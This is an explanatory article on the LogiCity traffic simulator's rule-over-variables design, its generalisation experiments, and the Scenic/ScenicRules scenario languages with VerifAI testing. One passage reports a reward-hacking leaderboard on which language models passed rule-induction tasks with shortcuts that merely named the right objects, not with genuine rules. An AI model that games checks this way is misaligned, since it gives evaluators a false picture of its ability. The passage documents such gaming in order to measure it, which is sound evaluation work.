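Each rule has two variables, so three agents can fill it in nine ways. In the elderly rule, X must be an ambulance, which leaves three ways. Y must be old, which leaves only the ambulance as X and the pedestrian as Y. RightOf(pedestrian, ambulance) is true, so the ambulance stops. In the bus rule, only the bus can be X. Every condition holds when the pedestrian is Y, so the bus also stops. The police rule has no effect because no agent can be Y.

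The elderly pedestrian walks on at normal speed. In expert mode, four of the seven Stop rules exempt elderly agents and the other three apply only to cars, buses or ambulances, so an elderly pedestrian never stops.

If a police car replaces the bus and everything else stays the same, the elderly rule gives the same result, since neither of its variables referred to the bus. The bus rule no longer has a possible X. The police rule now has a Y but still no X, because it exempts ambulances and police cars and the pedestrian is not a car. The Slow rule for police cars requires two young agents and the Fast rule requires a reckless one, so neither applies. The police car therefore drives at normal speed past the same pedestrian who made the bus wait.

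The swap can also change what another agent does. Suppose each city has an ordinary car away from any junction, with the bus in one city and the police car in the other close by on its left. In the city with the bus, no rule applies to the ordinary car, so it drives normally. In the city with the police car, the ordinary car stops because the police rule applies, with the ordinary car as X and the police car as Y.

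| Agent | City with the bus | City with the police car |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | Stop (elderly rule) | Stop (elderly rule) |
| Bus or police car | Stop (bus rule) | Normal |
| Elderly pedestrian | Normal | Normal |
| Ordinary car | Normal | Stop (police rule) |

The ordinary car has the same attributes, position and route in both cities. A controller in its place that had encountered police cars only in other surroundings could easily drive on. The two cities also continue to diverge after this step, because the police car has moved and the bus has not. Once the pedestrian is no longer beside the bus, the bus moves off at Fast, because another rule in expert mode makes a bus go fast whenever it does not have to stop or slow down.

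### Why rules over variables fit any agent mix

The second city needed no rule changes because the rules don't name particular agents. If they did, each would be a propositional statement, such as "if pedestrian 3 is next to bus 1, bus 1 stops". In a city of 12 agents, replacing the single rule about stopping near ambulances would take 132 such statements, one for every ordered pair of different agents, and a thirteenth agent would require 24 more. After the swap, every statement about bus 1 would refer to a vehicle that no longer exists, and none would cover the police car until somebody added new ones.

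*LogiCity* points out that most earlier test beds for neuro-symbolic AI, such as visual Sudoku, have rules of this kind. This does little harm in Sudoku, because the grid has the same cells in every puzzle. But a city's population changes, and facts a learner has picked up about particular agents don't apply to new ones.

Video game developers often control characters with behaviour trees, which are hand-written branching scripts that determine what each character does next. LogiCity instead applies one set of rules to every agent, and a new agent needs only its attributes and a priority.

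This generality is limited to what the predicates can describe. A tram would need an IsTram predicate, and probably its own rules, or LogiCity would treat it according to its other labels. The slides for *LogiCity* show an example city with trucks, but none of the 17 published predicates is for trucks, so the user of that city must have added one.

A rule can also hold in a city where no agent ever triggers it. The bus rule, for example, holds in a city without buses, but a test there cannot show whether a controller has learned it. Choosing an agent mix therefore also means choosing which rules to test. In LogiCity's own tests, learned controllers did markedly worse when the mix changed.

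### What differs between two cities

Two LogiCity cities with the same predicates and rules differ in their agent lists and in the agents' starting points and destinations. These differences determine everything else, including the agents' routes, which agents meet and which have to wait.

A new city can keep the same agent mix, however. For a task in which a model predicts agents' actions from pictures, Li and colleagues built training data in two ways. In the random setting, they generated 100 cities, each with its own agent mix. In the fixed setting, they chose one mix in advance and ran the simulation 100 times from different random starting positions. They ran every simulation for 100 steps and discarded the first ten, which gave about 8,900 training images.

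The street map seems to stay the same, although *LogiCity* compares the simulator to games in which "maps and agent settings could be randomly generated in different runs", and its pseudocode lists the map as both an input and something the program generates. The paper describes no method for laying out new streets, and its accounts of the experiments mention new agent mixes and starting positions but not new streets. A controller that does well in LogiCity's test cities has therefore shown it can handle new road users, probably on familiar streets.

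### Drawing the city with generated icons

The simulation needs no images because its rules work on labels. One task does need them, and for that LogiCity turns the grid into a colour image seen from above. Li and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 for 40 descriptions of each of 17 categories, which are eight map features and nine attributes that describe what an agent is. One description begins "a modern white ambulance car with red crosses". Stable Diffusion XL, a model that produces images from text, generated about 2,000 icons from the descriptions. A human expert then selected 50 to 200 icons for each category.

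The program draws a city by picking icons at random from these collections and placing them on the grid. The same traffic can therefore look different from one image to the next, which tests whether a model has learned what an ambulance is or only memorised one drawing of it.

The method works less well for attributes with no obvious appearance. A novice driver, for example, is hard to draw from above. One model recognised 98% of the cars in these images but only 7% of the police cars and 2% of the novices. Low scores on this task may therefore be due as much to the drawings as to the logical reasoning it requires.

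### Costs and limits

The user has to write rules that never conflict and never bring traffic to a permanent halt, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. Conflicts arise easily, even in the simple rule set shown in the slides for *LogiCity*, where a novice driver slows next to a pedestrian and any agent stops at an occupied junction. The Slow rule lacks the condition Not(Stop(X)), so a novice next to a pedestrian at an occupied junction would have to stop and slow down at the same time. The expert rules include this condition, which avoids the conflict.

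Two cars are enough to cause a permanent halt, or deadlock. Suppose a user writes a rule that a car at a junction stops if another car is also there. Each car stops for the other, and since the facts are the same at the next step, neither ever moves. The published rule adds the condition that the other agent has higher priority. Since each agent has a single priority number, every group of waiting agents contains at least one that no other outranks, and that one can go.

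Two sensible rules can still produce a deadlock. A car waiting because the junction is occupied could be standing where the car inside needs to go, and the car inside will then stop to avoid a collision. One-way lanes make this unlikely but do not rule it out for every rule set a user might write.

LogiCity also has no temporal logic, which can express order and duration. A rule can use only the facts of the current step, so a user can't write that a car must stop for three seconds before it enters a junction, or that whoever arrived first goes first. A driver who loses sight of an ambulance behaves as though it had never been there. Fremont and colleagues' Scenic, by contrast, lets users state conditions over time.

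The simulation is also deterministic, so the same agents, starting points, goals and ego actions always produce the same run. This makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but it also means that every other road user obeys the rules perfectly. Even the reckless drivers follow a rule, which makes them go fast when another agent is at a junction and they are not required to stop or slow down. No one runs into the road or ignores a right of way by mistake, so these cities cannot be used to test how a controller copes with someone who does. Li and colleagues suggest introducing randomness with fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.

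LogiCity also acknowledges that its rules may not match real life, and some in the expert set do not. Ambulances are exempt from the rule against imminent collisions and stop only for an elderly agent on their right, so an ambulance will drive straight at a stationary car. Buses never travel at normal speed, and ordinary cars stop in the middle of a street when a police car is close by on their left. A controller that masters these rules has learned the useful skill of applying conditions to whichever agents are present, but it would be dangerous to let it drive by them on real roads.

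Li and colleagues propose deriving future rule sets from real-world data instead of writing them by hand. They also say driving researchers would need a better map and a wider choice of actions than the current four speeds.

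## What happened when LogiCity's agent mix changed between training and testing

Li and colleagues ran two experiments in LogiCity in which the test cities had a different agent mix from the training cities. In one, a controller drove the ego agent to a goal. In the other, a model predicted the agents' next actions from a picture of the city. Learned controllers performed worse with the new mixes, though those with a logic-like structure declined less. Training the prediction models on a hundred different mixes instead of one raised one measure of accuracy and usually lowered another.

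### The path-following task

The ego agent has a fixed route and chooses Stop, Slow, Normal or Fast at every step. The slides for *LogiCity* put the length of a drive at 50 to 100 steps. At each step the controller receives a reward, which in the first three difficulty modes comes to

R = −10·b − c/L − 3·o

Here b is the number of rules the ego agent breaks at that step, c is the penalty for its action, L is the length of the route, and o is 0 until the time limit passes and 1 afterwards. The action penalty is 5 for Stop, 2 for Slow and Fast, and 0 for Normal. On a route of length 50, one step of waiting therefore carries a penalty of 0.1, and breaking one rule carries the same penalty as 100 steps of waiting. Expert mode halves the penalty for a broken rule to 5, lowers the penalty for Stop to 3, and raises the penalty for Normal to 1.

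These are the rewards for testing. During training, Li and colleagues tuned the penalties for each learning method, because different methods needed different rewards to learn anything. DQN and NLM-DQN, the two controllers that matter most here, shared one training reward.

The easy mode's rules cover only positions and right of way, and the harder modes add rules about kinds of agent. In each mode, 40 validation drives are used to choose the best version of a controller, which is then tested on 100 other drives.

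The training cities contain every kind of agent that the rules mention. The validation and test cities have different and more complex mixes. In one hard-mode example, the training city has two elderly agents and the test cities have four. The test therefore changes the numbers and combinations of agents but adds no new kinds. The reinforcement learning controllers trained for 200,000 steps, and the team kept the version that did best on the validation drives. Because the validation mix also differs from the training mix, this choice already favours versions that handle unfamiliar traffic well.

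A drive counts as a success if the ego agent reaches its goal without breaking a rule and takes at most twice as many steps as the oracle, a program that has the rules and follows them. The oracle's success rate is 1.00 in every mode, so every drive can be completed successfully.

### Two networks that read the same facts

DQN, short for deep Q-network, estimates the reward for the rest of the drive after each of the four actions and picks the action with the highest estimate. The plain version reads the grounding as one long list of zeros and ones, and each entry has its own weights. "The agent in place 2 is an ambulance" and "the agent in place 4 is an ambulance" are therefore unrelated inputs. If ambulances mostly appeared in place 2 during training, the network has learned little about what to do when one appears in place 4.

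NLM-DQN puts a Neural Logic Machine, a network design from 2019, in front of the same kind of estimator. It works in four steps:

1. It folds the list back into tables. Predicates about one agent form a table with a row per agent, and predicates about two agents form a grid with a cell per pair.
2. Each layer computes eight new columns, which act as invented predicates, and uses the same weights for every row.
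3. To pass from pairs to single agents, a layer takes the largest value along a line of the grid, which plays the part of "there exists", or the smallest, which plays the part of "for all". From IsClose(X, Y) and IsAmbulance(Y) it can in this way build "some ambulance is close to X".
4. After the last layer, the program takes the ego agent's row and estimates the reward of each action from it.

What this network learns about one ambulance applies to every ambulance, regardless of its position in the list. But the network must still learn the rules from the training cities. If those cities happened to fit "stop for pedestrians unless an ambulance is near", the network could learn that pattern, and it would then fail in the first city where the pattern and the actual rule call for different actions.

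### Success rates on the new mixes

The table gives the share of the 100 test drives that each controller completed. The last three learners learned by copying 100 of the oracle's drives instead of practising on their own.

| Controller | How it learned | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Has the rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NLM-DQN | Practice, logic-like network | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
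| DQN | Practice, plain network | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| NLM | Copying, logic-like network | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| MLP | Copying, plain network | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| MaxSynth | Copying, search for written rules | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Random actions | Did not learn | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

NLM-DQN beat DQN in all four modes. Its lead in hard mode, twenty drives in a hundred, is too large to put down to chance, but its lead of five in medium mode could easily be chance. In expert mode, DQN completed only two more drives than random actions did.

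Random actions complete a few drives through lucky timing. In easy mode they completed seven. Li and colleagues also counted the drives in which at least one rule applied and the ego agent broke none. That count was zero for random actions, so no rule ever applied to the ego agent in those seven drives. With the oracle, at least one rule applied in every drive. A few points in each row of the table therefore probably reflect luck rather than a learned rule.

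MaxSynth's perfect score in easy mode is more relevant to the question of agent mixes. MaxSynth and a similar program, Popper, which also scored 1.00, search for explicit logical rules that explain the oracle's behaviour. These rules contain variables, as LogiCity's own do, so they still apply when the agent mix changes. Both programs did worse in harder modes because the search took too long. Li and colleagues gave them 300 seconds, about as long as other methods took to train. Popper ran out of time from medium mode onwards, and MaxSynth's score dropped to 0.25.

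The number of drives without a broken rule is a poor substitute for the success rate, since a controller can raise it by hardly moving. Li and colleagues also trained DQN on the exact map around the ego agent instead of the predicates. In hard mode, it then broke no rule in 56 of 100 drives, up from 12, but reached its goal in time only once. Its average reward, measured as the margin over random actions, was 2.69, the same as that of NLM-DQN, which completed 29 drives. Li and colleagues describe such controllers as overly careful. Learning to be so careful is understandable, since the penalty is 10 for a broken rule and 0.1 for a wait.

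### How much of the drop comes from the new mix

Li and colleagues also compared the same controllers on the training and test mixes, in medium and hard modes, using the average of the two rates. Every controller did worse on the test mix. The drops they mark range from 24% to 54%, and the logic-structured controllers lost less than the plain ones.

Some of that drop would have occurred even with a familiar test mix, because the test cities are also more complex. A single broken rule fails a whole drive, so success falls quickly as the number of decisions under a rule grows. A controller that gets 95% of these decisions right will get through ten of them without breaking a rule about 60% of the time, but if a busier city doubles the number to twenty, it will succeed only about 36% of the time. Training another controller on the test mix itself would help separate the two effects. If it does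 no better there than the one from the training mix, the drop is due to harder cities rather than the unfamiliar mix.

Li and colleagues also describe one step of a hard-mode drive where the combination of agents itself seems to have caused the failure. The ego agent sees two pedestrians inside a junction and an ambulance waiting at its edge, which had never occurred together in training. The right action is Stop, which NLM-DQN chose. DQN chose Normal and broke a rule.

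Under the hard-mode rules on the project page, *Advancing NeSy AI with Abstract Urban Simulation*, an agent at a junction must stop if anyone is inside it, unless the agent is an ambulance or elderly. If the ego agent was an ordinary one at the edge of that junction, the pedestrians alone required it to stop, and the ambulance made no difference. DQN would then have failed because an irrelevant agent was present, as one would expect from a network that learned responses to whole combinations of agents. But Li and colleagues picked this step as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

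### One mix or a hundred: the picture task

The second experiment tests more directly whether generating many mixes helps. A model receives an overhead picture of the city, along with each agent's position, size, direction and priority, and must predict the agents' next actions. The model does no driving, so one wrong prediction does not affect the next.

The model has a recogniser, which estimates which predicates are true, and a reasoner, which uses those estimates to work out the actions. The recogniser judges what kind of agent each one is from the picture and how two agents relate from the numbers. Li and colleagues compared two reasoners, the Neural Logic Machine (NLM) and a graph neural network (GNN), which adds information from the other agents to each agent's description. They also compared modular and end-to-end training. In modular training, the recogniser and reasoner learn separately,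 the first from the correct predicates and the second from the correct actions. In end-to-end training, the whole model learns only from the correct actions. This gave better predictions, but the values passed between the two parts may not have a meaning that a person could interpret.

For each combination, one model trained on the random setting's 100 mixes and another on the fixed setting's single mix. The two training sets are the same size, so any difference between the models comes from the variety of mixes, not the amount of data.

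All the models were then tested on the same 1,780 pictures, which also come from a single mix. It has 14 agents: an ambulance, a bus, two police cars, a novice driver, two reckless drivers, one ordinary car and six pedestrians, two of them elderly and three young. So the experiment measures how well training on a hundred mixes prepares a model for one particular new mix. The comparison might have come out differently with a test mix closer to the fixed training mix or further from it.

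### Two measures that disagree

Li and colleagues conclude that training on random mixes improved both reasoners. In hard mode, that depends on how the results are counted. The table shows the share of each action that the end-to-end models predicted correctly, with the number of test cases at the top.

| Model and training | Slow (4,155) | Normal (2,882) | Fast (715) | Stop (6,488) | Plain accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
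|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN, one mix | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| GNN, 100 mixes | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| NLM, one mix | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| NLM, 100 mixes | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Plain accuracy is the share of all 14,240 predictions that are correct, so common actions dominate it. Weighted accuracy divides each action's share of correct predictions, r, by the number of times the action occurs, N, and then rescales:

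weighted accuracy = Σ(r/N) / Σ(1/N)

With these counts, Fast makes up 5% of the cases but gets 65% of the weight, while Stop makes up 46% of the cases and gets 7% of the weight.

The GNN trained on 100 mixes correctly identified about 180 more Fast cases than the GNN trained on one mix, but about 1,330 fewer Slow cases. Its plain accuracy, which counts every case equally, was seven points lower. Its weighted accuracy was fourteen points higher because that measure gives the gain on Fast a weight of 65% and the loss on Slow a weight of 11%.

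A program that always gives the same answer can score well on either measure. In hard mode, always answering "Stop" would give a plain accuracy of 0.46, as good as or better than two of the four modular models. Always answering "Fast" would give a weighted accuracy of 0.65, better than any model that Li and colleagues trained for that mode. A simple compromise is to average the four shares with equal weight. The GNN then goes from 0.585 with one mix to 0.58 with a hundred, and the NLM from about 0.60 to 0.59. The two modular pairs also change by no more than about a point. In hard mode, more varied training seems to have changed which actions the models got right without making them better overall.

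One possible reason is that the models can barely detect whether a driver is reckless, which is what distinguishes these actions. According to the *LogiCity* slides, the rules for this task make ordinary drivers slow down inside a junction, while reckless drivers keep to normal speed there and may go fast when approaching one. In the pictures, however, a recogniser trained on random mixes identified only 16% of the reckless drivers. A model that cannot tell the two apart has to guess, and its guesses will depend on the share of reckless drivers in its training cities, which would differ between a hundred random mixes and one fixed mix.

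The evidence for variety is better in easy mode, which has only Slow, Normal and Stop. Random mixes raised the GNN's plain accuracy from 0.85 to 0.87 and its weighted accuracy from 0.78 to 0.82. They raised the NLM's plain accuracy from 0.83 to 0.85 and its weighted accuracy from 0.71 to 0.79. Li and colleagues also took models that had learned the easy rules and continued training them on growing portions of the hard-mode data. With random mixes, the NLM needed about half of the hard data to match a model trained from scratch on all of it. The GNN did not catch up even with all the data, and both models struggled to catch up when trained with a single fixed mix.

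### Language models and people in 2024

Li and colleagues also gave a small version of the picture task to people and to language models current in 2024. Instead of showing a picture, each question listed in words every predicate that was true in a scene and asked which of four actions one agent would take next. The language models first saw five worked examples, and the questions came from cities with different agent mixes from the examples. In one published pair, the example city has 12 agents, with two ambulances and no bus, and the question's city has 14 agents, with one ambulance and a bus.

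On 117 questions about novice and reckless drivers, people answered 81.2% correctly, GPT-4o 59.0%, GPT-4 39.6%, GPT-3.5 33.0% and GPT-4o mini 29.6%. Random guessing scored 25.3%. The people had read more examples than the models, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. GPT-4o found 80% of the Fast cases but only 32% of the Stop cases, which Li and colleagues attribute to common-sense assumptions, such as reckless drivers always going fast. People found 83% of the Stop cases but only 48% of the Fast ones, because they had inferred Stop rules that were too general.

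OpenAI has since replaced all four models several times. A more recent test of the same ability uses logic puzzles instead of cities. The *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* ranks language models on 1,000 tasks in which they must find a rule that fits the examples. A checking program then renames the objects and applies the rule again. A genuine rule still works, but a shortcut that merely lists the right objects by name fails. This is the smallest possible change to the objects, since only their names are new. OpenAI's o3 Mini gave a genuine, correct rule in 62.2% of tasks and a shortcut in 140 of them. GPT-5 Nano, at its higher reasoning setting, managed 51%, with 325 shortcuts, of which 173 were among the 250 hardest tasks. Both are small models from 2025, so their scores are a lower bound on what current models can do. The shortcuts show that a model can answer every example correctly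 without having found the rule, which testing with the original names would never reveal.

### New mixes or better-learned rules

NLM-DQN's lead could mean that it is robust to new agent mixes, or that it learned more of the rules and would have led on any mix, including the one it trained on. The two are hard to separate in LogiCity because a controller that has the rules exactly can't fail on a new mix, as MaxSynth's easy-mode result demonstrates. The smaller drop of the logic-structured controllers is evidence for robustness, but the test cities were also harder. A cleaner measurement would take steps at which the same rule applies and compare a controller's errors on surrounding combinations that occurred in training with its errors on combinations that did not, such as the ambulance and the two pedestrians.

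The ability in question is compositional generalisation, the handling of new combinations of familiar parts. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, define it by two conditions: the parts are distributed alike in training and testing, and no combination from training appears in the test. They then separate three kinds of change, using puzzles in the style of Sudoku that a model has to read from an image:

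- **New entities.** The clues in the training puzzles use the digits 0 to 4, and those in the test puzzles 5 to 9. The rules stay the same.
- **New relations.** Training puzzles require only that certain cells all differ. Test puzzles add arithmetic constraints.
- **New rule combinations.** Training puzzles yield to simple deductions, and test puzzles need long chains of them.

The examples of new entities and new relations do not fit the definition very well, since digits that never appeared as clues and constraints that never appeared at all are hardly familiar parts. LogiCity's held-out mixes fit it better, because the training cities contain every kind of agent that the rules mention. For the same reason, a good score on them does not show how a learner would handle a new kind of agent or a new traffic rule. Li and colleagues tested new rules separately, by moving learners from easy to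 medium mode. The NLM reached its best result with 30% of the medium-mode data, so it learned the additional rules quickly but still needed examples of them.

Shahid and Rothe compared three models. The first maps the image to the finished solution in a single step. The second starts with the correct symbols and learns only to reason, gradually adjusting its guesses until they satisfy the rules. The third learns to read the image while also learning to reason in steps. In their summary for the AAMAS 2026 conference, they report that the single-step model deteriorated sharply under all three kinds of change, even where it had been accurate on familiar puzzles, and that the third model held up much better. In several cases the third model also did better than the one that started with the correct symbols.

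They conclude that linking images to symbols does not by itself produce sound reasoning. Their single-step model is weak evidence for this, because it never learns the symbols as such and receives feedback only on the finished solution. Their stepwise models also have an advantage over LogiCity's controllers, because the rules are part of the model. When the researchers test new relations, they add the new rules to the model, while a controller in LogiCity has to work out the rules from rewards or examples.

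LogiCity's own results support the conclusion more directly. In the path-following task, all controllers receive the correct predicates, so they cannot make recognition errors, but the best learner completed only 29 of 100 drives in hard mode. GPT-4o also received the correct predicates, in plain words, and chose the wrong action in 41% of cases.

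## Scenic and ScenicRules: programs that describe a distribution of traffic scenes

Scenic is a programming language in which a variable can stand for a range of possible values, each with a probability, so each run of a program produces a different concrete scenario. The user starts from one encounter, such as a car turning across another's path, and marks which of its details may vary. In LogiCity, by contrast, the user writes traffic rules for a whole city and the encounters follow from them. Fremont and colleagues developed Scenic at the University of California and use it to train, test and debug systems such as self-driving cars.

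### What a Scenic program contains

The simplest Scenic statement creates an object. `Car` alone creates a car, and defaults give it a random point on the road, a heading along the direction of traffic and a random model. Adding `left of spot by 0.5` puts the car's right-hand edge half a metre to the left of a chosen point, `spot`. Scenic picks the model first, because the car's position depends on its width, which varies by model. If the author replaces the car with a bus, Scenic moves the vehicle's centre further left, and the rest of the line can stay the same.

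`Range(20, 40)` draws a random number between 20 and 40, and `Uniform` picks a random item from a list. The keyword `require` adds a condition that every scene must meet. By default, objects must also lie inside the simulated area, not overlap, and be visible to the ego agent. An author can switch off the visibility condition for an agent that should start out of sight.

Scenic enforces these conditions by rejection sampling. It redraws the whole scene whenever a condition fails, so it runs forever if no scene can meet one. If a value drawn from `Range(0, 1)` is required to exceed 0.5, the accepted values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. To save attempts, Scenic first removes starting positions that could never work, such as points too close to the kerb for a car to fit, or too far from a junction for the car to reach it in time. Fremont and colleagues found that this pruning could cut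 the number of attempts by a factor of three or more, and that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds.

Agents move according to behaviours, which are small functions that issue commands, such as braking, at each time step. A behaviour can contain interrupts, so that a car, for example, follows its lane, brakes when something comes within five metres, and then resumes. A program can also impose conditions on the whole drive, such as requiring the ego agent to enter a junction. Scenic can check these only by running the simulation, so a failed attempt uses more computing time.

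### One program, line by line

Indaheng, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation*, published a library of 25 Scenic programs. In one of them the ego agent drives straight through a four-way junction while an oncoming car turns left in front of it. Here is an abridged version with shortened names:

```
 1  param map = 'Town05'
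 2  model scenic.simulators.carla.model
 3  param cruise = VerifaiRange(7, 10)
 4  param turnSpeed = VerifaiRange(7, 10)
 5  param brakeForce = VerifaiRange(0.5, 1.0)
 6  param gap = VerifaiRange(10, 20)
 7  behavior Careful(route):
 8      try: do FollowRoute(route, cruise)
 9      interrupt when anythingWithin(gap): take Brake(brakeForce)
10      interrupt when anythingWithin(5): terminate
11  junction = Uniform(*fourWayJunctions)
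12  egoLane = Uniform(*junction.incomingLanes)
13  egoRoute = straightOn(egoLane)
14  turnRoute = leftTurnFromOpposite(egoLane)
15  ego = Car on egoLane, with behavior Careful(egoRoute)
16  turner = Car on turnRoute.start, with behavior FollowRoute(turnRoute, turnSpeed)
17  require 20 <= (distance from ego to junction) <= 25
18  require 15 <= (distance from turner to junction) <= 20
19  terminate when (distance from ego to its start) > 70
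```

Lines 1 and 2 select one of CARLA's hand-built towns and the simulator. Lines 3 to 6 leave four numbers open: the two target speeds in metres per second, how hard the ego agent brakes, and how close another object must come before it brakes. `VerifaiRange` works like `Range`, except that a search tool may choose the value.

Lines 7 to 10 define how the ego agent drives. It follows its route, brakes when anything comes within the chosen gap, and ends the simulation when anything comes within five metres. When both interrupts apply, the one written later in the code takes precedence. An engineer can test a different controller by substituting it for this behaviour.

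Line 11 picks a four-way junction in the town at random, and line 12 picks one of the lanes leading into it. Lines 13 and 14 look up the route straight ahead and the left turn from the opposite side. In the original, this takes several lines that search the map's list of manoeuvres. Lines 15 and 16 place each car at a random point on its lane. Lines 17 and 18 keep only scenes in which both cars start at suitable distances, and line 19 ends the run once the ego agent is 70 metres from its start.

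| What varies between samples | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| The junction and the side from which the ego agent arrives | The town |
| Each car's distance from the junction | Two cars, both of the same Lincoln model |
| Each car's target speed | The ego agent goes straight on, and the other car turns left |
| How hard and how early the ego agent brakes | No pedestrians, cyclists or other traffic |

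The program's parameters bring the two cars to the junction at similar times. Ignoring the time they need to pick up speed, the ego agent arrives after 2.0 to 3.6 seconds and the turning car after 1.5 to 2.9 seconds. In most samples the turning car gets there first, so the ego agent has to slow down for it.

The sampler may need many attempts to satisfy both distance conditions. If both lanes were 100 metres long, a random point would fall in the right five-metre band one time in twenty for each car, so only one scene in 400 would meet both conditions. An author could avoid most of the failed attempts by placing the cars at the right distance from the start.

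### Searching for failures with VerifAI

A sampler that ignores earlier results spends most of its runs on situations the controller handles well. VerifAI, a toolkit that Scenic's developers built alongside the language, can instead use the result of each run to choose the next. It takes a Scenic program, the system to be tested and a measure of success, and scores each run. For example, if the car must always stay more than 2.5 metres from a pedestrian, the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 2.5, so a negative score is a failure and a small positive one is a near miss.

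VerifAI can use these scores in several ways. Cross-entropy optimisation gradually shifts the probabilities towards values that tend to cause failures. The multi-armed bandit method returns to values that have caused failures but also keeps trying others, so that it does not find the same failure repeatedly.

Indaheng and colleagues used the bandit method to test LaneGCN, a neural network that predicts where nearby cars will go. They ran 120 simulations for each of five programs and counted a run as a failure if the predictions missed by more than a set distance. The failure rate was 3.4% when the ego agent waited to turn right at a three-way junction and 36% in the program above. It reached 51% when the ego agent turned right while an oncoming car turned left into the same road.

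These percentages depend on the search as well as on LaneGCN. A search for failures will find more of them than random sampling from the same ranges, so 36% is not the chance of a failure at an ordinary junction. Indaheng and colleagues did not run a random sampler for comparison, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

A Scenic program also helps explain a failure after it is found. Fremont and colleagues started from a single image in which a neural network misidentified a car, wrote a program that reproduced the scene, and then varied one aspect at a time. This led them to a gap in the training data. They replaced part of the data with generated images, keeping the set the same size, and the network improved on its original test.

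### Rerunning simulated tests with a real car

A failure in simulation matters only if a real car would also fail. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether simulated failures also happened on a real car at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They built a detailed copy of part of the site in the LGSVL simulator and ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source self-driving system, in both the simulator and a real Lincoln MKZ.

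In the Scenic program, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, stopped partway and then continued. The program randomized three values: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they stopped (1 to 3 seconds). A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. VerifAI generated 1,294 cases, and 2% were unsafe.

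The team chose seven cases from these to run on the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe cases, and two safe by a wide margin. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The team ran each case several times, for 23 runs in total.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Same result as in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
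| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Safe by a wide margin | 5 | 0 | 100% |

Of the 15 runs in the two groups that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) stayed safe on the track. Of the eight runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe on the track, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. If the simulation and track results were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but the eight runs repeat only two cases.

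Despite the 93.3% figure, simulation may not be reliable enough to rule out danger. About 1,268 of the simulated cases were safe. If one in fifteen of those were unsafe on the track, that would make about 85 real failures, compared with about 16 from the 26 cases marked unsafe in simulation. The true number is probably much lower than 85, because the team deliberately chose most of the safe cases it tested on the track from near the unsafe ones. But when failures are rare, even a simulator that is usually right about safe cases can miss most failures.

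The distances also differed. The safe case that went wrong had a minimum distance of 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in one track run. Another case ranged from about 3 to 14 metres over five runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To find out how much difference remained, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the runs again with the actual track timings, five times each. At the worst point, the real and simulated drives were 5 to 11 metres or seconds apart, while repeated simulations of the same case differed by 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

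The team attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding and going ahead. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day, so using simulation to choose which cases to run saves a lot of work.

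Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, proposed a way to check simulated failures against real data without a test track. Their algorithm searches recorded driving data for scenes that a given Scenic program could have generated. Engineers can then see whether the system also fails on the real images. The method covers only single moments, so it suits failures of perception better than failures of driving. A recorded scene can match even if it contains extra road users, so the program specifies which road users must be present but not the full agent mix.

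### How ScenicRules scores a drive

A single distance threshold can't measure good driving, because a car sometimes has to cross a lane marking to avoid a collision. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) combines Scenic programs with 19 objectives ranked by priority. They include avoiding collisions with pedestrians and with vehicles, staying on the road, keeping clear of others, obeying the speed limit, reaching the goal and keeping passengers comfortable. Each objective has a formula that determines whether a drive violates it and by how much. For collisions, the amount depends on the kinetic energy involved.

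The error value of a drive is the sum of the weights of the objectives it violates. Each objective has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of objectives ranked below it. In an example from Chang and colleagues with four objectives, avoiding collisions ranks highest, with three below it, so it weighs 2³ = 8. The next has two below it and weighs 2² = 4. The last two share the bottom rank and weigh 2⁰ = 1 each. A drive with a collision and too little clearance on the right has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9.

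Doubling the weights makes a collision outweigh the other three objectives combined, since they add up to only 6. Dividing by the maximum of 14 scales the score to between 0 and 1, so this drive gets about 0.64. But the error value doesn't depend on how serious each violation is, so missing the clearance by a centimetre raises it as much as missing it by a metre.

Nineteen objectives allow more than 10³⁵ possible rankings, so Chang and colleagues sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. Users can reorder the groups to suit the situation, so that for an ambulance on duty, making progress can outrank keeping to the correct side of the road. In a dataset where people had chosen between pairs of drives, the default ranking agreed with their choice 80.9% of the time. Individual people agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

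### How ScenicRules chose its scenarios

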